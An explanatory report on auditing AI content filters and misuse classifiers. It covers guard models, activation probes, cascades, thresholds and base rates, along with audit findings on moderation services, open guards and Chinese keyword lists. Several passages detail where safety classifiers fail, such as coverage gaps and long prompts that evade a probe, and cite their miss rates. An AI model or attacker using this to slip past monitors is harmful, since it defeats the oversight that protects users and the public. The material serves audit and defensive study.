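# Auditing the internals of content filters and misuse classifiers

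## What content filters and misuse classifiers are, and what can be audited

Content filters automatically screen what people send to an online service and what the service sends back. Some are lists of forbidden words. Others are misuse classifiers, which are models that score text, images or conversations for harmful use so that the system around them can block, reroute or review the material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has compared its classifier for nuclear-weapons queries to an email spam filter. The comparison is fair, and like spam filters, misuse classifiers sometimes flag harmless material by mistake.

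Chatbots also refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that they built classifiers at Google DeepMind because this training is not dependable enough by itself.

An audit of a classifier tries to establish which harmful inputs it lets through, which harmless ones it blocks, and why. Auditors can investigate the first two by running many test cases. The third is harder because nobody wrote down the rule that a modern classifier applies. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a set of labelled examples, and whatever rule results is spread across millions or billions of weights.

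### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how manufacturers make a live vaccine. The question is innocent, but an honest answer involves growing a virus, which is close to topics that operators restrict.

Screening can start before the model responds. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads: the typed message, files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services. A user may therefore trigger a classifier by attaching an article, even if nobody in the conversation has discussed it yet.

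In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models (the safety report released with them in mid-2026), OpenAI describes a check that runs while the model writes its answer. On two of the three models, activation probes monitor the numbers that the model computes internally. If those numbers fit a pattern associated with harmful content, the system pauses the output to the user while a separate check examines it. Generation then either resumes or stops for good.

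All conversations on the three models also go through a two-tier screen. The first tier is a fast topical classifier that determines only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The vaccine question very likely does, so it goes to the second tier, a language model trained to reason through a safety policy in writing. This model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. An ordinary account of vaccine manufacture should pass.

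What happens after a flag depends on the operator and the subject. On Claude Opus 5.5, requests that Anthropic counts as dual-use biology (useful for good or harm) go to the less capable Opus 5, and the user is told of the switch. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are blocked outright. Human reviewers mostly judge patterns of use, after individual answers have been sent or blocked. At OpenAI, accounts that reach set risk levels may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, who may restrict or ban them.

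### The main designs

A keyword list is the simplest filter and the only one that a person can read in full. Each entry is a word or a pattern, and a match triggers the filter's action. An auditor who has the list can work out every decision without running the filter.

An image-matching filter reduces each uploaded picture to a short fingerprint and compares it with stored fingerprints of pictures already known to be prohibited. An inspector who has the code can check the comparison rule. But the inspector can't see the original pictures from the fingerprints, so they must either trust that the stored fingerprints came from prohibited pictures or verify it some other way.

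A guard model is a separate language model or text encoder trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and most of it can't be audited by reading it directly. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guard model, with 0.3 billion weights against 7 to 27 billion in the models it is compared with. The model takes a prompt, a response or the pair, computes a probability for each of 14 categories of harm, and assigns every category that reaches 0.5. A prompt that receives any harm category counts as unsafe. Since the code and weights are public, an auditor can read the categories, the 0.5 threshold and the final rule. The weights matter most, but nobody can tell by looking at them which sentences will reach the threshold. Finding out takes experiments such as activation patching, which copies one component's activations from one run of the model into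 another to measure that component's effect.

Some guard models take the policy as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an open-weight model that receives a written policy together with the content and produces a verdict with its reasoning. Being able to read both the policy and the reasoning helps an auditor, but the reasoning is also a model output and needs checking against the verdicts. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform this model, so legibility does not guarantee accuracy.

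An activation probe doesn't need a separate model to read the text. It is a small classifier trained on the activations that the protected model already computes while answering. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model as the classifier. A linear probe's weights would fit on a few printed pages, but they explain little until somebody has worked out what the activations represent.

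An exchange classifier evaluates a response together with the prompt that produced it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company adopted this design because some responses look harmless without their prompts, and that the change required 50% more compute.

Developers usually save compute with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and sends suspicious cases to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues used a probe as the first classifier and set two cut-offs on its score. The system allows requests that score below the lower cut-off, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty was large.

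An auditor can easily read the order of the stages and the cut-offs, and they matter a good deal because a request that scores low at the first stage never reaches the second. The cascade therefore misses whatever the first classifier misses, however good the more compute-intensive second one is. OpenAI reduces this risk on two of its GPT-5.6 models by running two kinds of topical classifier and escalating whatever either one flags.

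### Scores, thresholds and rare harm

Most classifiers give each input a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The threshold affects both the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs flagged, and the miss rate, which is the share of harmful inputs not flagged. Many papers report recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. OpenAI reports that on deliberately difficult test cases, the GPT-5.6 screen had recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so its miss rates were 5.2% and 19.4%.

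Both rates can look excellent while most flags are wrong. Take 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 true flags and misses 10 harmful exchanges. The other 999,900 exchanges yield about 1,000 false flags. Of some 1,090 flags in all, roughly 8% are correct. In general, if a share *p* of inputs is harmful, the classifier catches a share *r* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then

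share of flags that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. Psychologists call neglecting this the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict misconduct by AI models, applies the term to detectors that appear to perform well but overwhelm their users with false alarms. The 0.1% in the example is not a pessimistic figure. Anthropic reported that one of its cascades refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of live use, and at that rate the example would still produce about 500 false flags for 90 true ones.

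Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In the table below, the middle row is the example just given, and the other two rows are invented to show this effect.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100 | False positive rate | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 98 | 1% | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Middle | 90 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 8% |
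| Higher | 60 | 0.01% | about 100 | about 38% |

Catching eight more harmful exchanges adds about 9,000 false flags. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a flag triggers. Refusals would annoy 9,000 people, but they may not notice a second check by a better classifier, so the first stage of a cascade can run at a low threshold.

Detectors perform in tests much as the arithmetic predicts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines classifiers meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One ranked cases fairly well, with a 0.879 chance of scoring a random attack above a random non-attack. It still gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases, two hundred times the share in the example above, and the threshold was aimed at catching 80% of attacks.

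A false positive rate means little without a description of the harmless inputs it was measured on. The same detector's alerts were right 11.7% of the time when all the non-attacks were ordinary, and 3.9% of the time when all of them were "hard negatives", cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of everyday short prompts and 14.09% of innocent security questions that resembled attacks.

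Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding whose inconvenience counts. Kramár and colleagues made this decision explicit by choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 on false flags for everyday traffic, 5 on misses and 2 on false flags for the innocent security questions. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language chatbots, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review if the classifier's uncertainty reaches 0.45, and otherwise allows it. A second setting lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts. Auditors can dispute these numbers if they know them. If they receive only the verdicts, they cannot tell whether a classifier was badly trained or was well trained but given a lenient setting.

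Some classifiers give nearly all their scores as zero or one, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs a label directly with one that first reasons in text. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and it kept about a tenth of its recall when limited to 1% false positives.

Retraining a classifier, unlike moving its threshold, can in principle reduce both false positives and false negatives. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards to block many harmless requests, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a safety margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, in August, Anthropic revised the written rules behind the biology classifier,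 used them to make new training data and retrained it. In testing, switches to a weaker model over biology fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use content. After this retraining, an audit of the June classifier would have been out of date.

### Four ways a classifier fails

An error rate measures how often a classifier fails, but not why. The causes are easier to separate in a harmless example, such as a film forum that uses a classifier to hide spoilers.

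If the forum's staff trained the classifier only on films, it may miss a post that reveals the end of a novel. This is a coverage gap, a kind of unwanted content that the classifier was never built or trained to detect. Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic publishes a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not address, including game cheating and automated ticket-style purchasing. It leaves some of these items to other classifiers. Other gaps reflect the limits of what the developers knew. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that general guard models lack the specialist knowledge to recognise harmful requests in finance, medicine and law. The paper's guard model, trained on examples from those fields, beat WildGuard, a leading general one, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

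Now suppose that most of the spoilers in the training data contained the word "ending". The classifier may learn the word instead of what makes a post a spoiler. It would then hide a post praising the music over the ending credits and let through a spoiler phrased differently. A shortcut is a surface feature like this one, which predicted the label in training but doesn't determine whether content is harmful. The usual training method makes shortcuts likely. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss-safeguard explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy, only examples that people labelled under it, and has to infer the boundary from what the examples share. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a symptom of shortcuts in three published guard models, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite, which became more likely to flag harmless text as it contained more words typical of attacks. The paper's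 own model flagged none of the harmless text.

The forum might also have trained its filter on two-line posts and then opened a section for long reviews. The reviews might cover the same subject and break the same rules, but they would no longer resemble the training examples. This is called distribution shift, and it can sharply raise a filter's error rate. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts. In their tests, it missed 13.69% of short attack requests and 99.13% of attack requests in very long prompts. It flagged only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so anyone who checked only the false positive rate would have thought it was working well.

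The reply "It was the butler" is harmless if the question was who served the drinks, but a spoiler if the question was who committed the murder in a film. A classifier that sees only the reply cannot get both cases right, however many isolated replies it is trained on. Specialist vocabulary causes a milder version of this problem. Choi and colleagues give the example of "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value credited to an asset. The missing context may also lie outside the conversation. Anthropic observes that much security testing is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and with what authorisation, and the text may not reveal either.

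One failure can have more than one of these causes. They look alike from outside because each produces a wrong verdict, but they need different remedies. Adding new categories of training data closes a coverage gap but doesn't help a classifier that receives only half of the conversation.

### What an auditor may receive

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. Black-box access lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and activations, and lets the auditor retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. The questions an auditor can answer about a misuse classifier depend largely on which of these materials are available.

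| Material | What the auditor can ask |
|---|---|
| Block or allow decisions | Which test inputs pass? What are the two error rates on a chosen test set? |
| Scores | How near was each input to the threshold? What would another threshold have done? |
| Training data and labelling policy | Which kinds of harm are absent? Which surface features go with the harmful label? |
| Weights and activations | Which components produce the score, and what happens to it when one of them changes? |

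Access to a filter's decisions alone, the first row of the table, is still useful to an auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because black-box tests show how the actual system behaves in use. Casper and colleagues object that the space of possible inputs is far too large to cover, so the results depend on which ones the tester thought of. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the system to pass it without fixing the flaw. Nor can a tester study a filter apart from the rest of the system. When the nursing student's question is refused, the cause may be the topical classifier, the safety policy or the chatbot's own training.

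Operators have begun to give selected testers more access than this. Anthropic gave government red teams (testers authorised to try to defeat the safeguards) direct access to classifier scores, and reports that the scores helped them refine their attempts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute the classifier labels, the exact wording of the policy and the written reasoning of the second-tier monitor. Both arrangements are grey-box. There is no settled standard yet for how far such access should go, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the audited company.

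*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. This omission matters most for coverage gaps, because an auditor can more easily notice that a data set contains no novels than tell from the weights that a classifier would ignore them. Shortcuts are better suited to internal study, since the data can suggest a suspicious word and an experiment on the components can test whether the score depends on it. To check for distribution shift, an auditor needs a sample of live traffic to compare with the training data. To check for missing context, a diagram of what each classifier receives may be enough.

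Reading internals appeals to auditors because the other records are poor at revealing misses. In the worked example, 10 harmful exchanges lie among some 998,900 that raised no flag, so a reviewer sampling at random would read about 100,000 exchanges for each one found. Attackers can recognize a miss at once because they know what they asked for and can see whether they got it. If the system is closed, they see only its outputs, and an auditor with access to the weights and activations has an advantage over them. An open-weight guard model removes that advantage because attackers can download the same files.

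Reading a classifier's internals can reveal exploitable gaps before attackers find them only if it points to a failure that nobody had already found by sending queries, a test on the running system confirms that failure, and the operator learns of it in time to fix it.

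## Audits that only send queries: moderation services and open guard models

Outsiders who audit a commercial moderation service usually have only black-box access. Even so, by choosing inputs that test which features of a text affect the output, they have learned a good deal about how these services classify text.

Most of these audits concern hateful and abusive comments, because that is what the public services screen for. The same methods would work on any misuse classifier.

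### Working out a rule from its answers

A functional test suite is a collection of short texts with known right answers, grouped by the ability they test. One group may contain replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and another sentences with a negation. If a classifier fails most of one group and little else, it has a specific weakness that would not be visible in an overall error rate.

Auditors can measure how a single word affects a score by submitting pairs of sentences that differ only in that word. For example, a service might score "My straight neighbour is kind" at 0.08 and "My gay neighbour is kind" at 0.60. The word accounts for the whole difference, since nothing else changed. Auditors average such differences over thousands of pairs. Most pairs are short and bland because the method needs sentences that mean the same thing about either group. If a sentence plays on a stereotype,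 swapping the group also changes what the rest of the sentence implies.

Attribution methods estimate how much each word in a text contributed to its score. The best known is SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. It hides some of the words, resubmits the text and records how the score changes. A word's effect can depend on which other words are visible, so SHAP averages that effect over every order in which the words could be revealed.

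Suppose the service flags any text that scores above 0.5, and it gives "My gay neighbour is kind" a score of 0.60, which is a false positive. The auditor hides only "gay" and "kind", to keep the arithmetic short. The scores are invented.

| Visible, besides the other three words | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.10 |
| "gay" only | 0.70 |
| "kind" only | 0.06 |
| Both words | 0.60 |

If "gay" appears first, the score rises by 0.60, from 0.10 to 0.70. If it appears after "kind", the score rises by 0.54, from 0.06 to 0.60. The word's contribution is the average of the two, 0.57. Calculated the same way, the contribution of "kind" is −0.07, the average of −0.04 and −0.10. The two contributions add up to 0.50, which equals the difference between the score with both words hidden and the score of the full sentence. The service flagged the sentence because of the word "gay", which has no bearing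 on whether the sentence is hateful.

For a text of *n* words, the contribution of word *i* is

the sum, over every set *S* of the other words, of [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* plus *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

where *s* is the number of words in *S* and *f*(*S*) is the score when only those words are visible. For each word of a 20-word sentence there are more than half a million such sets, so auditors usually settle for estimates. There is also a weakness that more computing can't cure. Sentences with holes in them are unlike anything a classifier normally reads, and its scores for them may be odd.

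### Early findings, and the end of Perspective API

Many of the early audits tested Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) Perspective scores comments for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to make people leave a discussion. By 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*.

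In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues published Jigsaw's own evidence of identity-term bias, in which harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because they named an identity. They built 77,000 sentences from templates, half of them toxic, so that they could change the identity and keep the rest of the sentence the same. Jigsaw later ran a public competition on the problem. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call that openness rare among commercial providers.

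Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that academic classifiers disproportionately flagged African American English, whose surface features were associated with the hateful label more often than those of white-aligned English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that harmful-content detectors still disproportionately flag text resembling African American English, even when it never mentions race.

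Röttger and colleagues addressed such concerns in 2021 with HateCheck, a suite of functional tests for hate-speech detectors. Perspective had fewer specific weaknesses than the academic models but still performed poorly on negation, reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech). It sometimes over-flagged particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any. HateCheck had no tests for dialect, so this result could not confirm or contradict the findings of Sap and colleagues.

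Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe a 2023 study that rescored a standard set of prompts. About 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, even though the models' answers were the same.

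Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw won't help users migrate, and says there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 data sets. Researchers will be able to study those scores after the shutdown, but they won't be able to run new text through the classifier.

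### Five commercial services in 2024

The most comprehensive audit of commercial services is *Lost in Moderation*, by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025). Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective. The texts came from four public data sets, each half hateful and half not, and they compared results for eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

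The table gives error rates on two of the data sets. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments with explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on implicit hate, which conveys contempt through stereotype or insinuation.

| Service | Explicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Implicit: harmless texts flagged | Implicit: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
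| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Every service missed a larger share of implicit hate than of explicit abuse. Perspective's good result on explicit abuse deserves some suspicion, because its developer, Jigsaw, also published the Civil Comments data set. Perspective's documentation reports near-perfect ranking of toxic above non-toxic text, but Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues reproduced that figure only on Civil Comments, not on the other three data sets.

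Some of the errors came from thresholds. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate, Perspective scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 82.9% of the time, but only 61.6% of its verdicts were right. Its threshold was too high for these texts, so it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

The services over-moderated harmless text about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Google's was the most extreme, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services were more likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people, and implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. They moderated text about women most accurately. Text about disability was subject to both errors. Google flagged nearly all the harmless ToxiGen texts about disability, while most services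 often missed hate against disabled people.

Differences in error rates between groups don't prove that a service reacts to the group itself, because the texts about one group may be harder to classify or less accurately labeled. The audit therefore ran paired sentences, 25,738 built from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from real posts. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores on every service. The word "gay" raised them the most, by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service reacted strongly to Muslim and Jewish terms in harmless sentences. In most samples, Latinx terms scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people. OpenAI's endpoint was the least biased overall.

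Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues then applied SHAP to the misclassified texts from two of the data sets. This took more than a million queries, and two of the services needed two weeks of continuous requests. Identity words such as "gay", "jews" and "hindu" were among the largest contributors to false positives. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. In the missed texts, the words that lowered the score were often pleasant ones such as "lucky" and "health".

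Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses alongside the SHAP results. For most services, a large share of the false positives were neutral or descriptive sentences that mentioned a group. These two readers also disagreed with some of the test data's labels. Depending on the service, they judged 2% to 13% of the false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the misses to be harmless. The error rates in the table therefore include some label noise, but too little to explain the pattern. The paired sentences, which don't depend on labels, show the same pattern.

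### Do the services agree, and have they improved?

A platform that changes its moderation supplier also changes the standard it applies to hate speech. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran over 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups through seven systems: the OpenAI and Mistral moderation endpoints, Perspective, and four general-purpose language models. Average scores for the same hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint.

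Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99 to control sentences that praised white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's classifier relies mainly on which group a sentence names, and OpenAI's on what the sentence says about that group. By comparing scores with verdicts, they also recovered each company's undocumented threshold, about 0.63 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI. Auditors can use queries to reconstruct a simple final rule like this almost perfectly, but they learn much less about the computation that produced the score.

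*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparable audit, repeated an earlier test of hate-speech detectors on text written by language models. It compared nine detectors, including Perspective and OpenAI's newer omni-moderation model, mainly by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct) into one number from 0 to 1. On the original data, omni-moderation and the older OpenAI model both scored 0.838, just below TweetHate, an academic detector, at 0.844. All the detectors did much worse on comments written by people, where omni-moderation scored 0.520.

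Eight years after Dixon's paper, all but one of the nine detectors still wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Perspective flagged 87 correctly and 508 wrongly, including a sentence by someone who was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues suspect that their thresholds caused these errors, rather than the old bias against the word "gay". They had set the thresholds to give each detector its highest F1, and the problem disappeared when they reran the analysis on the original study's results. A threshold that suits a whole data set can evidently work badly for a single group. The new labels are also imperfect, since a language model assigned them and disagreed with human readers on 12.4% of a checked sample.

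All of these audits choose their own test texts, so none can measure how much harm a service misses in ordinary use. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) could estimate this in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* because the social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels for text and images. The researchers read 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and 1,000 random ones. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels, but found 4.5 times as much harmful content in the random posts as the service had, which puts its recall at about 22%. They also used labelling delays to infer which labels were automatic. The median delay was 7 seconds for "porn" and more than 8 days for "rude", which suggests that people apply the "rude" labels, and Bluesky's transparency report is consistent with this.

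### Open guard models on specialist subjects

Anyone can download an open guard model and test it without rate limits or fees. Researchers have used this access mostly to measure errors on subjects that general test sets cover poorly.

*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guard models detect hateful and toxic text well but often miss stereotypes about groups. Meta's widely used Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of about 0.90 on one data set and zero on others. This coverage gap was fairly predictable, because the guard was built to detect toxic content.

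Testing a guard's specialist knowledge is harder because the tester needs that knowledge too. To test guards in finance, medicine and law, Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write prompts around them, and asked experts to annotate 2,275 test items. Some of the labels are still debatable. One published example of a harmful prompt concerns arbitrage betting, which isn't always illegal, according to the accompanying explanation, so a guard that lets such a prompt through has arguably made no mistake.

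Biology has the same difficulty, with higher stakes. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested six open guards on 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 did best, judging about 58% of the 73 tasks correctly. It caught 76% of the red-team tasks but also refused 55% of the routine ones. A filter that allowed everything would have been right on 40 of the 73 tasks, or 55%, so the best guard was only slightly more accurate than no guard.

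LatchBio reports that the weakest guard, Nemotron, was correct roughly 28% of the time, but the company's own breakdown implies about 52%, since Nemotron caught 9% of the threats and accepted 88% of the routine work. Either way, it offered almost no protection. Mistral's Shieldstral failed differently, by tending to score threats below harmless tasks. A random threat had only a 41% chance of scoring above a random harmless task, and changing the threshold cannot correct that ranking.

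The reasons that the guards returned were also poor. Llama Guard 4's weapons category flagged legitimate research 34 times and threats three times. The routine tasks that the guards refused most often all named a familiar disease or hazard, such as malaria, and LatchBio suspects that the names alone triggered the refusals. That would be similar to how the comment filters react to the word "gay".

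These results come from a small test by a company with a commercial interest in uninterrupted biology research. With 33 threats, a catch rate of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 87%. Many of the tasks also fell outside the guards' training data, as LatchBio acknowledges, and only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. The test provides little evidence about the company-run systems that combine several safeguards. It does show that an operator shouldn't assume that an open guard that does well on general benchmarks also covers biology.

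Those benchmarks may be too easy. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million weights that reads the text once and outputs a label. It averaged an F1 of 82.90 out of 100 on 13 standard tests. GuardReasoner-1B, which is three times the size and writes out its reasoning first, averaged 82.05 and needed about 100 times the computation. Because the two models differ in size and design, Na also trained a 1.24-billion-weight model with and without reasoning on the same 127,465 examples. It scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

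Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning, or that moderation may never have needed it. The guard seemed to reach its decision before reasoning, which supports the second explanation. When Na generated the reasoning afresh several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A probe of the model's activations supported what these repeated queries had suggested, finding the model as confident near the start of its reasoning as at the end.

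The first explanation matters more to an auditor, because a high score on an easy test is weak evidence about hard inputs. Results on LatchBio's harder tasks offer a hint, though from only one reasoning guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. It caught 8 of the 33 threats and refused 11 of the 40 routine tasks, so its reasoning was little help there either. It often mentioned that a task could be dual-use and then reasoned to the wrong verdict.

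Comparing guards only by F1 score can hide large differences, even on the easy tests. When Na set both guards to flag 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%, although their F1 scores were similar.

### What the answers leave out

Queries can establish that a classifier makes an error and roughly how often, but they are much worse at establishing why. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues found that Google's service was poor at judging text about Muslims. They expected the paired sentences to reveal a strong reaction to Muslim terms, but did not find one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" were responsible, but say that explaining the discrepancy needs further research. Even a clear SHAP result can show only that a word such as "gay" raised a score. Showing how the classifier came to treat the word that way would require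 the training data or experiments on the model's components.

Queries also cannot show that there are no other errors. If an auditor sends *n* randomly chosen harmful inputs and the classifier catches them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the classifier's miss rate on such inputs is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 inputs, that limit is about 0.1%. It applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. Coverage can also be incomplete. Dixon's templates contain no terms for disability, and the real posts contained few, so the paired sentences in *Lost in Moderation* could not settle whether the classifiers make errors on text about disabled people.

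Perspective over-flags African American English. The cause might be the people who labelled the training data, their instructions or the comments they saw, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell which. Questions like this may soon be impossible to answer, because Jigsaw is shutting the service down. The researchers have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines when it does.

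## Case reports: filters whose code or weights outsiders inspected

Outsiders can sometimes inspect a filter without the operator's permission. If the filter runs on users' own phones or computers, the operator has to ship its rules with the software, and some developers publish their filters outright. Researchers have inspected keyword lists, two image filters and a guard model in these ways. The keyword lists were the easiest to read and the guard model the hardest.

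### Keyword lists in chat applications

China holds internet companies responsible for what their users write, so chat applications there block messages that contain words on a list. Most check messages on the company's server. A few check them on the user's computer, so the application has to keep a copy of the list there. Some companies encrypt that copy, but then the application has to hold the key too.

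In *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues reverse-engineered two chat programs, Sina UC and TOM-Skype (a version of Skype for the Chinese market). They recovered the keys to the programs' encrypted keyword lists and downloaded the lists daily for more than a year and a half, ending in January 2013. The lists contained 4,256 different keywords, of which the two companies shared only 138, or 3.2%. The researchers infer that the authorities gave companies general guidance rather than a common list.

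Some of TOM-Skype's keyword lists were used only for surveillance. If a message contained a keyword from one of these lists, the program displayed the message as usual and sent a copy to the company. An auditor who sent test messages therefore could not have discovered these lists.

The files also showed that in September 2012, TOM-Skype's staff added surveillance keywords about a territorial dispute with Japan but encrypted them in a format the program no longer used, so the keywords did nothing. The staff added them again the next day with the same mistake, and they still didn't work four months later. Internal audits are meant to find faults like this one, which had no visible effect from outside.

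An auditor who reads only a filter's keyword list, and not its code, can misjudge what the filter does. For *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues collected 17,547 keywords from four Chinese video platforms. One platform, Sina Show, had a file of 2,709 keywords but used only 888 of them to block chat messages. Another, 9158, replaced all the English letters in a message with asterisks if there were six or more, and this rule was on no list. The researchers could not get the lists from three other platforms, which filtered messages on their servers.

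The video platform YY stores its list of censored keywords in its app, and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had been checking the list for updates every hour since 2015. The group could therefore establish in *Censored Contagion* (2020) that YY added 45 keywords about the new coronavirus on 31 December 2019, one day after doctors in Wuhan tried to raise the alarm, and removed five of them on 10 February 2020.

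WeChat filters messages on its server, so Citizen Lab's researchers had to send news articles from test accounts and cut each blocked article down to the few words that triggered the block. They found 132 blocked combinations in January and 384 more in the first half of February, and conclude that WeChat expanded its censorship in February. That is plausible, but the articles presumably also mentioned the virus more often by then, and it is hard to separate the two explanations with queries.

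Queries also can't detect a filter that is switched off. Knockel (2022), in *Cross-Country Exposure*, found a list of 2,442 mostly political keywords in MY2022, the app that China required for everyone attending the 2022 Winter Olympics. The app contained code that could use the list to censor messages, but it apparently never ran that code.

Queries can be enough to study a list that is actively blocking text. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) used only queries to find 1,045 keywords that Apple would not engrave on products for mainland China, although the researchers say they probably missed some rules. When they repeated the tests six months later for *Engrave Condition* (2022), Apple had ended its Chinese political filtering in Taiwan but not in Hong Kong.

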